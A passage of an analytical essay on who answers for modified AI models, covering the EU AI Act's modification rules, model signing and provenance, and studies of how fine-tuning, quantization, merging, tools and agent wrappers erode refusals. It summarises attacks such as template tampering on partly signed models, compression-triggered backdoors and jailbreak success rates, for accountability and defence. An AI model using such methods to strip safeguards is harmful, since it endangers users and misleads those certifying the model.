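The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor guide to what the change did. Experiments have shown that fine-tuning on a few examples can undo a model's refusals. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 examples of 500 tokens each would take 2.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, a hundred million times below the threshold. Quantization needs little or no training, so a host could compress a model severely and still stay far below the threshold. More broadly, *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, questions whether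 training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, measure of a model's risk.

The European Commission gives several reasons for setting the threshold so high. In ordinary EU product law, an altered product may count as new if the changes are important and meant to modify its performance, purpose or type, and the Commission wants a comparable standard for models. A modification that meets the threshold probably changes the model enough for regulators and later companies to need new documentation. It probably also uses a lot of new data, to which the copyright duties would apply. The threshold is relative because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would be harder on companies that fine-tune large models. The Commission also says in its published answers that a high threshold lets most companies adapt existing models without much regulatory burden.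 It concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today, but expects more to do so and may revise its approach.

The Commission argues that when a modification is this large, the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how the systemic risk will change. This implies that the developer can presumably foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own risk assessment. For the most capable models, the Act therefore leaves responsibility for small fine-tunes largely with the developer, much as supporters of developer liability would like. The Act leaves a gap for less capable models. The 70-billion-parameter model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, falls below the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed. Its developer owes some documentation at most, the fine-tuner owes none, and the Act's rules for models require neither of them to test whether the tuned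 model is safe.

A lower threshold would not have helped the burned customer. As the provider of a modified model, the builder would have had to describe its manuals and adopt a copyright policy, but not to check the gas advice. Although the one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who does the paperwork, it is bad at identifying dangerous changes.

The rule is most worrying for very capable open-weight models, because a cheap fine-tune can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Commission could argue that a small fine-tune with drastic effects makes whoever did it a provider, since the one-third threshold is only an indicator and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. Its published answers make that harder to argue, because they describe the threshold as the dividing line. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court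 of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### When a use makes a company the provider

The Act has no compute threshold for uses. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, either because of what they do (sorting job applicants or assessing credit, for example) or because they are safety components of certain regulated products. Under Article 25, a company that did not build a system can still become its legal provider. The Commission's consolidated text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, gives three ways this can happen:

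- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants falls under the last of these, even if it does no training. The chatbot's seller then stops being the provider of that system. This is the clearest example in the Act of a duty passing to whoever chose how the model would be used.

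The employer takes on a lot of work, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider must run a quality management system, assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and keep the technical file for ten years. It must also write instructions for deployers that state the accuracy it measured and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger people. Deployers must follow those instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight.

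The signed declaration is the closest thing in the Act to a safety certificate for a finished product. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the signer assesses its own system, because outside bodies assess only the biometric systems on that list. Regulated products may need an outside assessment under their own laws.

### What the July 2026 amendments add

An employer that has just become a provider has to produce evidence about a system that somebody else built. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, is meant to help. The original Act already required the first provider to cooperate with the new one. Under the amended version, the first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access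 for testing and validation.

Disclosing failure modes matters most here, because they are the safety information that Annex XII leaves out. A company that had seen its assistant give gas advice to unqualified people would have to tell a new provider that took over the system for a high-risk use.

But the first provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification are stricter on a related question, according to datalawgy's summary, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A company cannot keep its own product out of the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if it promotes those uses in its marketing. It would make sense to treat the opt-out from cooperation the same way,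 though the amended Article 25 does not expressly do so.

The other main duty requires a provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) makes clear that this duty is also older than the amendments. The new text adds AI models to the list of things supplied, which removes any doubt that model developers are covered. It also makes breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the agreements will in practice have to cover matters such as model updates, audit rights and help after incidents.

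People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence need no written agreement, but this exception does not cover general-purpose models. An open-weight developer that owes a builder no documents under Article 53 may therefore still need a written agreement with that builder if the product is high-risk. It is hard to see how this will work when anyone can download the weights anonymously. A developer could perhaps write the agreement into its licence, and the AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, but no standard licence can anticipate what every high-risk product will need.

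### Whether the boiler assistant is high-risk

Gas boilers fall under one of the product laws that the AI Act lists, and that law requires an outside assessment of the boiler. The assistant would therefore be high-risk if it counted as a safety component. The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. Systems used only for aspects of user assistance unrelated to safety do not count, but a system counts if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

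The boiler maker would argue that a chatbot on its website only assists users and is not a component of the boiler. The customer's lawyer would point to the burns, and would have a stronger case if the chatbot ran in the app that controls the boiler than if it only answered questions on a support page.

If the assistant is high-risk and carries the boiler maker's name, Article 25 makes the boiler maker its provider, whether the assistant came with the boiler or was added later. The boiler maker would then have to sign the declaration, relying on written agreements with its suppliers, even though it knows the least about the model. If the assistant is not high-risk, the Act requires very little beyond telling customers that they are talking to an AI. The assistant could lead to the same burns in either case, so the extent of the deployer's duties depends heavily on the definition of "high-risk".

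Even a high-risk classification would change nothing yet, because Article 25 applies only when the other high-risk rules do.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Model documentation under Article 53 | 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| The same, for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 25 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
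| Article 25 for AI in regulated products, such as boilers | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A boiler maker that launches its assistant in early 2028 could keep offering it unchanged without meeting those rules. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the product unchanged, even when an update would make it safer. But few AI products stay the same for long. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office is still drafting guidance on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain. The office will need to decide whether a host that switches from 16-bit to 4-bit weights has changed the product.

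## The view that each company should sign for its own work

Supporters of a chain of signed claims want each company to sign a statement of the work it did. The developer signs for the original model, the tuning service for the training run, and the host for any change it makes to the file, such as switching from 16-bit to 4-bit weights. Regulators may take years to decide whether that switch changes the product, but the host can sign for it without waiting for their decision. No company vouches for work it could not see, and each is responsible if its own statement is false.

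The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has worked out this idea in the most detail. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a "claimant model", in which the company that produces a model signs specific claims about it, such as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The company receiving the model first decides whether it trusts A, then checks the signature, and only then relies on the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the receiving company trusts A less in future.

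This arrangement needs no central certifier, because each buyer sets its own policy on whose claims to accept. The builder of the boiler assistant might accept any established developer's claim about a file's identity, but accept test scores only from two laboratories it knows. CoSAI's categories of claim cover a file's integrity, its provenance, and properties such as test scores. These categories match identity, provenance and safety claims fairly closely. CoSAI has no separate category for permission claims, though a developer could sign a statement of its licence terms in the same way.

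### From a file to a checked claim

If the developer wanted to certify that its model refused 97 of 100 requests for instructions on dangerous gas work, the developer would take the first five of these steps and the tuning service would take the last.

1. Hash the files. With SHA-256, a common choice, each file's hash is a 256-bit number, whatever the file's size. To save time on a very large file, the developer can split it into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, hash them in parallel, and hash the joined results: H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)).
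2. List the hashes in a manifest. A model is usually a folder that holds weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. A single manifest can cover the whole folder.
3. Attach the claim. In-toto is a standard format for statements about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, here the hashes, and a predicate, which is what the signer asserts about the subject. The predicate would give the score of 97 and the conditions of the test.
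4. Sign the statement. The developer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result.
5. Record the signature in a public log.
6. Verify before use. The tuning service checks that the signer is one it trusts and that the signature is valid. It then hashes its own copy of the files and compares the results with the manifest. Finally, it compares the claim with its own policy, which might require at least 95 refusals.

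OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, standardises the manifest and the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature sits in a separate file, so it works with any model format. When OMS launched in June 2025, it covered the identity of the files, but fields for other information, such as training data, had yet to be added. In the meantime, a developer could sign its test score as a separate in-toto statement.

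The manifest needs to cover the whole folder. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), companies commonly sign only some of the files, such as the weights, and leave out the templates and configuration files. An attacker can then change how the model behaves by altering a template, and the signature on the weights will still be valid. Signing the whole folder and checking the signature when the model runs would stop this attack, but people rarely do so on open model repositories.

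Private keys are a nuisance to look after, and anyone who steals one can sign anything with it. Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services, avoids long-lived keys. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The developer creates a new key and logs in through an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the key to that account for perhaps ten minutes, long enough to sign a model. The developer sends the signature, the certificate and the model's hash to Sigstore's public log, and no longer needs the key.

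The log accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It is a tree of hashes, in which each hash combines the two below it. To prove that an entry is in the log, Sigstore supplies the neighbouring hash at each level from the entry up to the root, which is about 30 hashes for a log with a billion entries. The log can also expose some frauds. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* points out that if a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in public. Someone at the company has to be monitoring the log to notice it.

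Signing a model takes little time. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 1.5 seconds. The 405-billion-parameter version, whose repository holds 2.3 terabytes of files, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. Checking can also be quick. Kliukovkin (2026) found in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing it afterwards adds up to 53%.

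### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature on a file does not show how the signer made it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of industry guidelines that grades how hard it would be to fake a record of how the file was made. The guidelines cover software builds, which turn source code into a finished program. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of a build is a training run, with the tuning service as the build platform. The levels below come from version 1.2 of the SLSA specification.

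| What the buyer checks | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | These are the files that the signer signed | How the signer made them; how the model behaves |
| Sigstore log entry | Which account signed, and that the signature is on public record | Whether the right person was using the account |
| SLSA Build Level 1 | A record of the build exists | Whether the record is true, since it is easy to forge |
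| SLSA Build Level 2 | A hosted platform produced and signed the record, and nobody has altered the file since | Whether somebody interfered during the build |
| SLSA Build Level 3 | The platform also isolated the build and kept its signing key out of the customer's reach | Whether the inputs were any good |

An SLSA level applies to a single build and doesn't depend on the levels of its inputs. A tuning run could therefore reach Level 3 even if it started from an unsigned model by an unknown uploader. The specification also doesn't cover code quality or producers who intend harm.

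An attack in May 2026 showed that malicious software can carry a valid signature. Attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a software project, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers planted code in a cache that TanStack's release process shared with less trusted jobs. When the release process loaded the code, the code copied the token that proved the process's identity, which the attackers then used to sign their own packages. The resulting attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and the build platform.

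The platform met only Level 2, although some reports described the packages as having Level 3 attestations. SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack by isolating the cache and the signing identity. A tuning service that shares a cache between customers could have the same weakness. Google, which helped build the model-signing software, likewise assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure when it promises trustworthy models.

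### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, such as its base model, datasets, software and licences. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as inventories for ordinary software. A model card may contain much of the same information, but mostly as prose for people to read. A host that learned of a poisoned dataset could search the bills of materials for thousands of models in seconds to find which ones used it.

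Most public models don't come with enough information to fill in such a bill. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The bills scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every bill had the basic fields that identify the model, and about 73% named a licence, but only 39% named a dataset. The section on limitations, safety risks and similar matters was on average less than 20% complete. A filled-in field counts towards the score even if the entry is false, so the bills could be less useful than their scores suggest.

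One remedy is to have the training platform write the bill of materials. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Ghent University prototype that does this. The customer uploads a dataset, a starting model and training settings, but cannot run any code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the bill along with an in-toto record of the run. This added about 0.4 seconds to each job, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

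If the tuning service worked like this, the builder could not misreport which manuals it had used. But the boiler maker would have to trust the tuning service, and anyone who stole the service's single signing key could authenticate any number of false bills. The prototype also achieves its security by restricting what customers can do. It trains only TensorFlow models for classification and regression on tables and images, so it could not have tuned the boiler assistant. It would accept poisoned data if the format was valid, and a platform of this kind would record the engineers' manuals accurately but would not detect that householders shouldn't follow them.

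A signed bill helps little if the next company never reads it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every model must pass before a company trains or deploys it. The gate checks for two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs of the run. Release claims cover the file's identity and format, any code inside it, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs. The gate then admits, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reason.

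In their worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If a trial run shows suspicious behaviour, such as unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model. Tan and colleagues have planned their evaluation but not run it, so nobody knows how often the gate would hold up harmless models. They also accept that a subtle backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare input, might get through.

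A gate could still help in the boiler case, because the boiler maker could refuse any assistant that lacks a signed gas-work test done at the precision the host uses. The builder would then have a commercial reason to run that test.

### What each company would sign for the boiler assistant

The builder appears twice in the table below, once as fine-tuner and once as application builder.

| Company | What it would sign | Evidence | What voids the claim |
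|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | These files are version 2 of the model; at 16 bits, it refused 97 of 100 requests about dangerous gas work; the licence allows repair advice | Hashes; the test questions, settings and replies; the licence | Fine-tuning, quantization or a change to the template |
| Tuning service | It trained version 2 on these 300 manuals, with these settings, and produced this file | The record its platform made during the run | Further training; evidence that somebody tampered with the platform |
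| Builder, as fine-tuner | Where the manuals came from and which readers they were for; how the tuned model scored on the gas-work test | A list of the manuals; test results before and after tuning | A change to the manuals; another tuning run |
| Host | It made this 4-bit file from the tuned model and serves this file | Hashes of both files; the conversion recipe, software version and settings | A new conversion, even at 4 bits; a switch to another file |
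| Builder, as application builder | The finished assistant passed a test with questions typical of its intended users | A test of the whole product, running on the host's service | A change to the model, instructions, tools or filter; a new kind of user |
| Boiler maker, as deployer | Who can use the assistant, and what warnings they see | Access settings; records of the live website | Opening the assistant to other users; a change to the warnings |

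A void claim may still be true. The original model did refuse 97 requests, but after tuning, that result no longer describes the model in use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each change to a model requires new hashes and a new signature, so the work builds up along the chain. CoSAI recommends linking each new signature to the earlier ones. An investigator could then trace the boiler model back to version 2.

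The claim about the finished assistant matters most, because only it covers faults that tuning and compression cause together. The builder is best placed to test the assistant, provided the host warns the builder before changing the file. If the builder had tested the assistant with questions from registered engineers, its claim would have lapsed as soon as the boiler maker offered the assistant to householders. Anyone who compared the builder's signed test with the boiler maker's signed list of users would have seen the mismatch before the accident. But someone would have had to compare them, and the obvious candidate is the boiler maker, which understands the model least.

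The host's claim is the hardest to support. A host could sign its 4-bit file, but the signature would be equally valid on a file with a backdoor and would not show that the file came from the tuned model. A better check is to repeat the conversion from the tuned model and see whether the result is identical. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigated whether outsiders could do this for the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common file format for compressed models. Two contained no model weights in that format, and none of the other 198 recorded enough about the conversion to repeat it. For 148 of them, an outsider could probably obtain the original weights and any calibration data, which the conversion software uses to identify the most important weights. They all lacked a record of how that software was built.

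Such details change the result because quantization chooses a scale for each small block of weights. To calculate a × b + c, some builds round once at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. This tiny difference can change which scale is chosen, and with it the stored weights. Two honest companies can therefore start from the same model and produce different files, and a buyer who sees a mismatch cannot tell whether anyone cheated.

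The gap looks fixable, at least for recent models. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories. They could reproduce only one from what the model cards disclosed, but after adding the rounding setting and the precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven exactly on one common type of processor. In their tests, a single software setting made different machines produce the same results, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked. When they recalculated the calibration data from the same text, however, they got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of data in one model. The host would therefore have to supply the original calibration file and sign its hash.

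Even an exact match shows only that the host converted the model honestly. An attacker can design full-precision weights that behave well until somebody compresses them, and repeating the conversion would reproduce the bad behaviour. The builder also needs to know whether the host is serving the file it signed, which requires checks on the running service.

### A signed claim can still be false

The obvious objection to this approach is that a signature proves who made a statement but not whether it is true. Even Meiklejohn and colleagues, who developed the model-signing software, accept this. If the tuning service signed a statement that it had trained on 300 manuals but had secretly added posts from a repair forum, its signature would still pass every check.

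CoSAI answers that a signature makes the lie traceable. The tuning service could not later deny making the claim or quietly edit it, and customers who discovered the truth could stop trusting the service. SLSA makes a similar argument for Level 2, which it expects to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs.

This answer is fairly good for large companies but weaker for small ones. Suppose a proper safety test costs £20,000, and a company caught inventing the results would lose everything it has. A builder with £200,000 would save money on average by lying unless it had at least a 10% chance of being caught. For a company with £20 million to lose, a 0.1% chance would be enough to remove that saving. Many false claims about models would be hard to catch, because the buyer would have to repeat the test or obtain the training data.

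The company also has to be findable. SLSA allows signers to use pseudonyms, and a Sigstore certificate may identify only an email account. That is enough to build a reputation, but a customer harmed by a false claim cannot sue a pseudonym. A buyer that relies on the threat of punishment should insist on a legal name, and preferably on a contract that makes the claim a warranty.

The threat of punishment does even less to prevent honest mistakes, which are the more likely problem in the boiler case. The builder may sincerely believe that its manuals are suitable for householders. Punishing false claims might make it check more carefully, but only if it realises there is something to check.

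CoSAI also exaggerates how much signing protects the signer. It says that being able to prove a model's integrity and lineage makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature could help a developer show that somebody else altered the file that caused the harm. But it would not excuse a fault in the file the developer signed, and a signed test score that was wrong could help the customer's case against the developer.

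### How many companies sign

Some large companies already sign their models. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has put an OMS signature on every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. Google's Kaggle, another model repository, has tried signing models automatically on upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that uses the uploader's existing Kaggle identity, so the uploader does nothing extra.

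Voluntary signing has been much less popular. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models were signed. PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, also offered optional signatures, but few publishers used them and many of the signatures could not be verified. PyPI dropped the feature in 2023. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, requires signatures. Most models will probably be signed only if model repositories also require signatures or add them automatically.

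Buyers also have to check the signatures, and few systems do this for them. Kliukovkin studied KServe, widely used software for running AI models on company servers. Each time KServe starts a new copy of a model, it usually downloads the files from a storage address without checking that they are the ones the operator approved. An add-on can verify signatures, but the operator has to set it up. A host using KServe's standard downloads could therefore serve a tampered copy of a properly signed boiler model without noticing. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe itself refuse any model that fails a hash or signature check, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

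## Whether a safety claim holds after the model is changed

A developer can usefully certify more if its score of 97 refusals in 100 requests still holds for the finished assistant. One test could then serve all 200 companies that build repair assistants on the model. If the score doesn't hold, someone further down the chain has to test again.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on harmless data can weaken their refusals. They used popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, including Alpaca and Dolly. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) attributes this to forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things.

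The choice of harmless examples greatly affects how much training weakens a model's refusals. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked examples from both collections by how much each was likely to weaken refusals. They then trained separate copies of three models on groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest group to the safest, and asked each copy harmful questions. The table gives the share of these questions that each copy answered after training on Dolly.

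| Model | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 57% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 15% | 5% | 3% | under 1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 1,000 harmless examples can leave it answering 3% of harmful questions or 71% of them, depending on which examples are used, even when the training settings are identical. This is a problem for a developer that wants its certificate to cover any fine-tune of up to 10,000 examples. A tuning service's screen for harmful training data would probably pass every group of examples tested.

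The certificate could limit the risk score of the training data instead of its quantity. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups of training data correctly for a model four times its size. But when Wang, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen's scores to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered 28% of harmful questions even after training on the safest group. Each model would need its own limit, which would then have to be checked.

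Testing a few lightly tuned copies also wouldn't show whether a safety claim holds after further tuning. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights changed a lot at first, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later, the weights changed more slowly, but the score fell below 1. A developer that tested only the early copies would have expected a much gentler decline.

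### Models that people have already published

Models fine-tuned in a laboratory may differ from the ones companies download. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested seven public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, both small models, on 15 benchmarks. They scored each model out of 100 on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general ability.

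The seven Llama derivatives lost an average of about 3 points on refusing harmful requests. (The paper's average of 4.9 includes the raw model from before Meta's safety training.) Individual results ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 14. The model that lost 14 had been trained on a content-safety dataset, and it also lost 30 points on cyberattacks.

The Qwen derivatives refused harmful requests about as often as the original, but their scores for accepting harmless ones fell by an average of 20 points. One derivative, trained to use tools, scored 18 points higher on refusing harmful requests but 30 points lower on accepting harmless ones. If the boiler assistant changed in this way, it would pass the gas test but refuse to explain how to reset the timer.

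These figures are rough. The three AI judges' labels all matched on only 22% of the replies. One Llama derivative lost only 2 points even though its maker had deliberately removed its refusals, so the test may not detect some serious changes. The sample was also small and favoured well-documented models.

Buyers cannot learn much about a modified model's safety from its model card. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models and kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained relevant keywords. An AI judge found that only 147 of those cards, or 11%, mentioned safety intentions or measures. A card could count as mentioning safety even if its maker had removed the model's refusals.

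### What a later model inherits

Hopkins and colleagues have proved that a model can lose the fairness its developer trained into it when someone else fine-tunes it. In their theorem, a base model computes N features of an input x, φ₁(x) to φ_N(x), and adds them up using weights w₁ to w_N. The fine-tuner keeps the features and chooses new weights, r.

Suppose the developer made the base model's output nearly independent of some attribute, such as a job applicant's sex. Let ε_p be the dependence that remains in the base model and ε_v the dependence in the tuned one. The fine-tuner has a different fairness aim, and η measures how far the tuned model falls short of it. Then

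(ε_v / ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η × C₆,

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and neither C₅ nor C₆ depends on that size. Nothing in the formula keeps ε_v small, so the fine-tuner can undo the developer's work. But a large ε_v requires large weights, and large weights require a large η, which means missing the fine-tuner's own aim by more.

The researchers also trained over 10,000 image classifiers. The more strictly they had made the base model fair, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness that fine-tuning could reach. Neither the theorem nor the experiment shows that refusals behave similarly. If they do, a developer cannot promise that its safety score will last, but its choices still limit what later companies can achieve. That would be a reason to keep the developer partly responsible even when somebody else does the final test.

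A second theorem in the paper covers a chain in which each company explains its own model's decision and passes the explanation on. The error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. If each step doubled the error, a chain of five models would multiply the first model's error by 16, not counting errors added along the way. This is a reason to be wary of assembling one claim from many. The theorem doesn't cover refusal scores, which aren't explanations of this kind, but testing the finished assistant avoids the problem.

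### Compression and merging

Quantization involves no further training and often leaves a model's refusals intact, but it can weaken them. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and numerical format. In nine of them, writing quality held steady while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8 points higher than the original on quality, so a host that checked only quality would have missed the drop in refusals.

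The effect can also go the other way. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit versions:

- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 35% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round refusals), down from 45%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.
- Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that had already begun. An AI judge put the increase at 6 points. Human labels put it at 19, with a margin of error running from 6 to 33.
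- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

"4-bit" is too vague a description for a certificate. Kadadekar found that two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B had refusal rates on harmful requests over 20 points lower than the original's, whereas Kaya's version complied with fewer jailbreaks. They used different conversion methods and different tests. Both found little change in refusals with another 4-bit method, Q4_K_M. Kaya concludes that the number of bits doesn't predict how refusals will change, so each compressed version needs its own comparison with the original. A developer's promise that its score holds "down to 4 bits" would therefore have to name the conversion method and probably the exact file.

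Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without training, so it uses none of the compute that counts under the EU's one-third rule. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), public repositories hold tens of thousands of merged models, and a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging models to add skills can make a safe model less safe.

Some safety claims hold up better than others when models are merged. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-tuned models with its base version. As the share of base weights rose, scores for avoiding toxic text fell, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. A developer might reasonably certify that no merge with the base model will add much knowledge of how to make weapons, without promising anything about which requests the merged model will refuse.

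### New instructions, tools and filters

An application builder can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, so the weights may still match the developer's hash even when the model's safety score no longer applies.

If the builder adds the instruction "refuse dangerous gas work", the gas score could improve partly because the assistant also refuses harmless questions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested eight kinds of safety instruction at three levels of clarity. The instructions mainly changed how readily models refused, and had less effect on how well they distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. Clearer instructions produced more refusals but did not reliably improve that distinction. A useful safety claim therefore has to report both the gas score and how often the assistant refuses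 harmless questions.

Tools can have a much larger effect. In one experiment in *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a model refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. The builder should therefore repeat the gas test with the search tool switched on, even if it only searches boiler manuals, and do the same after letting customers upload photographs. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models which handle images refuse less reliably when they use tools, although repeating the original request and image just before the final answer recovered some of the loss.

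An agent's written reply may not show what it did. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 34% of the harmful tool calls that went ahead came with a written refusal. A text-only evaluation would have counted those as successful refusals. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found, across 2,304 prompts, that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safely it used tools.

Safety test results also depend on the software around the model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models inside several scientific research agents. One agent raised compliance with plainly harmful requests from 2% to 72%, while others made little difference or reduced it. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 on its own, but on 38% to 60% when the model was inside an agent. A developer can't test all such software before releasing a model, and much of it won't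 exist yet.

There is less evidence on what happens when somebody removes a filter, but one experiment tested the effect of adding safeguards. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, set up as plain tool-using agents, refused none of the harmful tasks in a standard test. After the researchers added a safety-checking step and an explicit way to refuse, the models refused over 90% of the harmful tasks, but also about a fifth of the harmless ones. A buyer can learn very little about how a model behaves without such a safeguard from a score measured with it in place.

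### What repair methods recover

If changes weaken refusals in predictable ways, a standard repair might restore them and make retesting unnecessary. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) built a small add-on for each model family that they could attach to any fine-tuned member after a brief adjustment. They tried it on five model families, each tuned for four ordinary tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. Before tuning, the models gave harmful replies to an average of 32.2% of requests on three safety tests. Tuning raised this to 39.9%, and the repair lowered it to 28.4%, with almost no effect on task accuracy.

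On average, the repaired models did better than the originals, but in two of the five families they still gave slightly more harmful replies. The tests covered only single questions in text, without tools or long conversations. Wang, Kou and colleagues warn against treating SafeGene as a complete safety guarantee.

Their results also depend heavily on the judge. For fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the main AI judge found harmful replies to 43% of requests, while a second judge, given a sample from the same tests, found them for only 3%. The direction of the result is fairly believable, because both judges agreed that tuning made the model worse and that the repair helped. But a certificate that gave either percentage without naming the judge would be nearly meaningless.

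Other repairs have similar limits. Han and Takahashi extracted a patch from each original model and applied it to that model's public derivatives. On the Llama models, the patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than tuning had lowered it, but three of the eight patched models got worse on the four measures combined. Patched versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model refused harmless requests noticeably more often. The researchers advise companies to measure a patched model before deciding whether to release it.

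Gan and colleagues use signals from a safer model to steer a model's internal activity as it generates text, without changing its weights. They report gains of up to 22.2% on safety tests, mainly for models specialised in code and mathematics. Since this repair runs alongside the model, the builder would lose it by moving to a host that didn't offer it. Repairs look worthwhile, but each one changes the product again, so the builder has to test the result.

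### Writing a claim that someone can rely on

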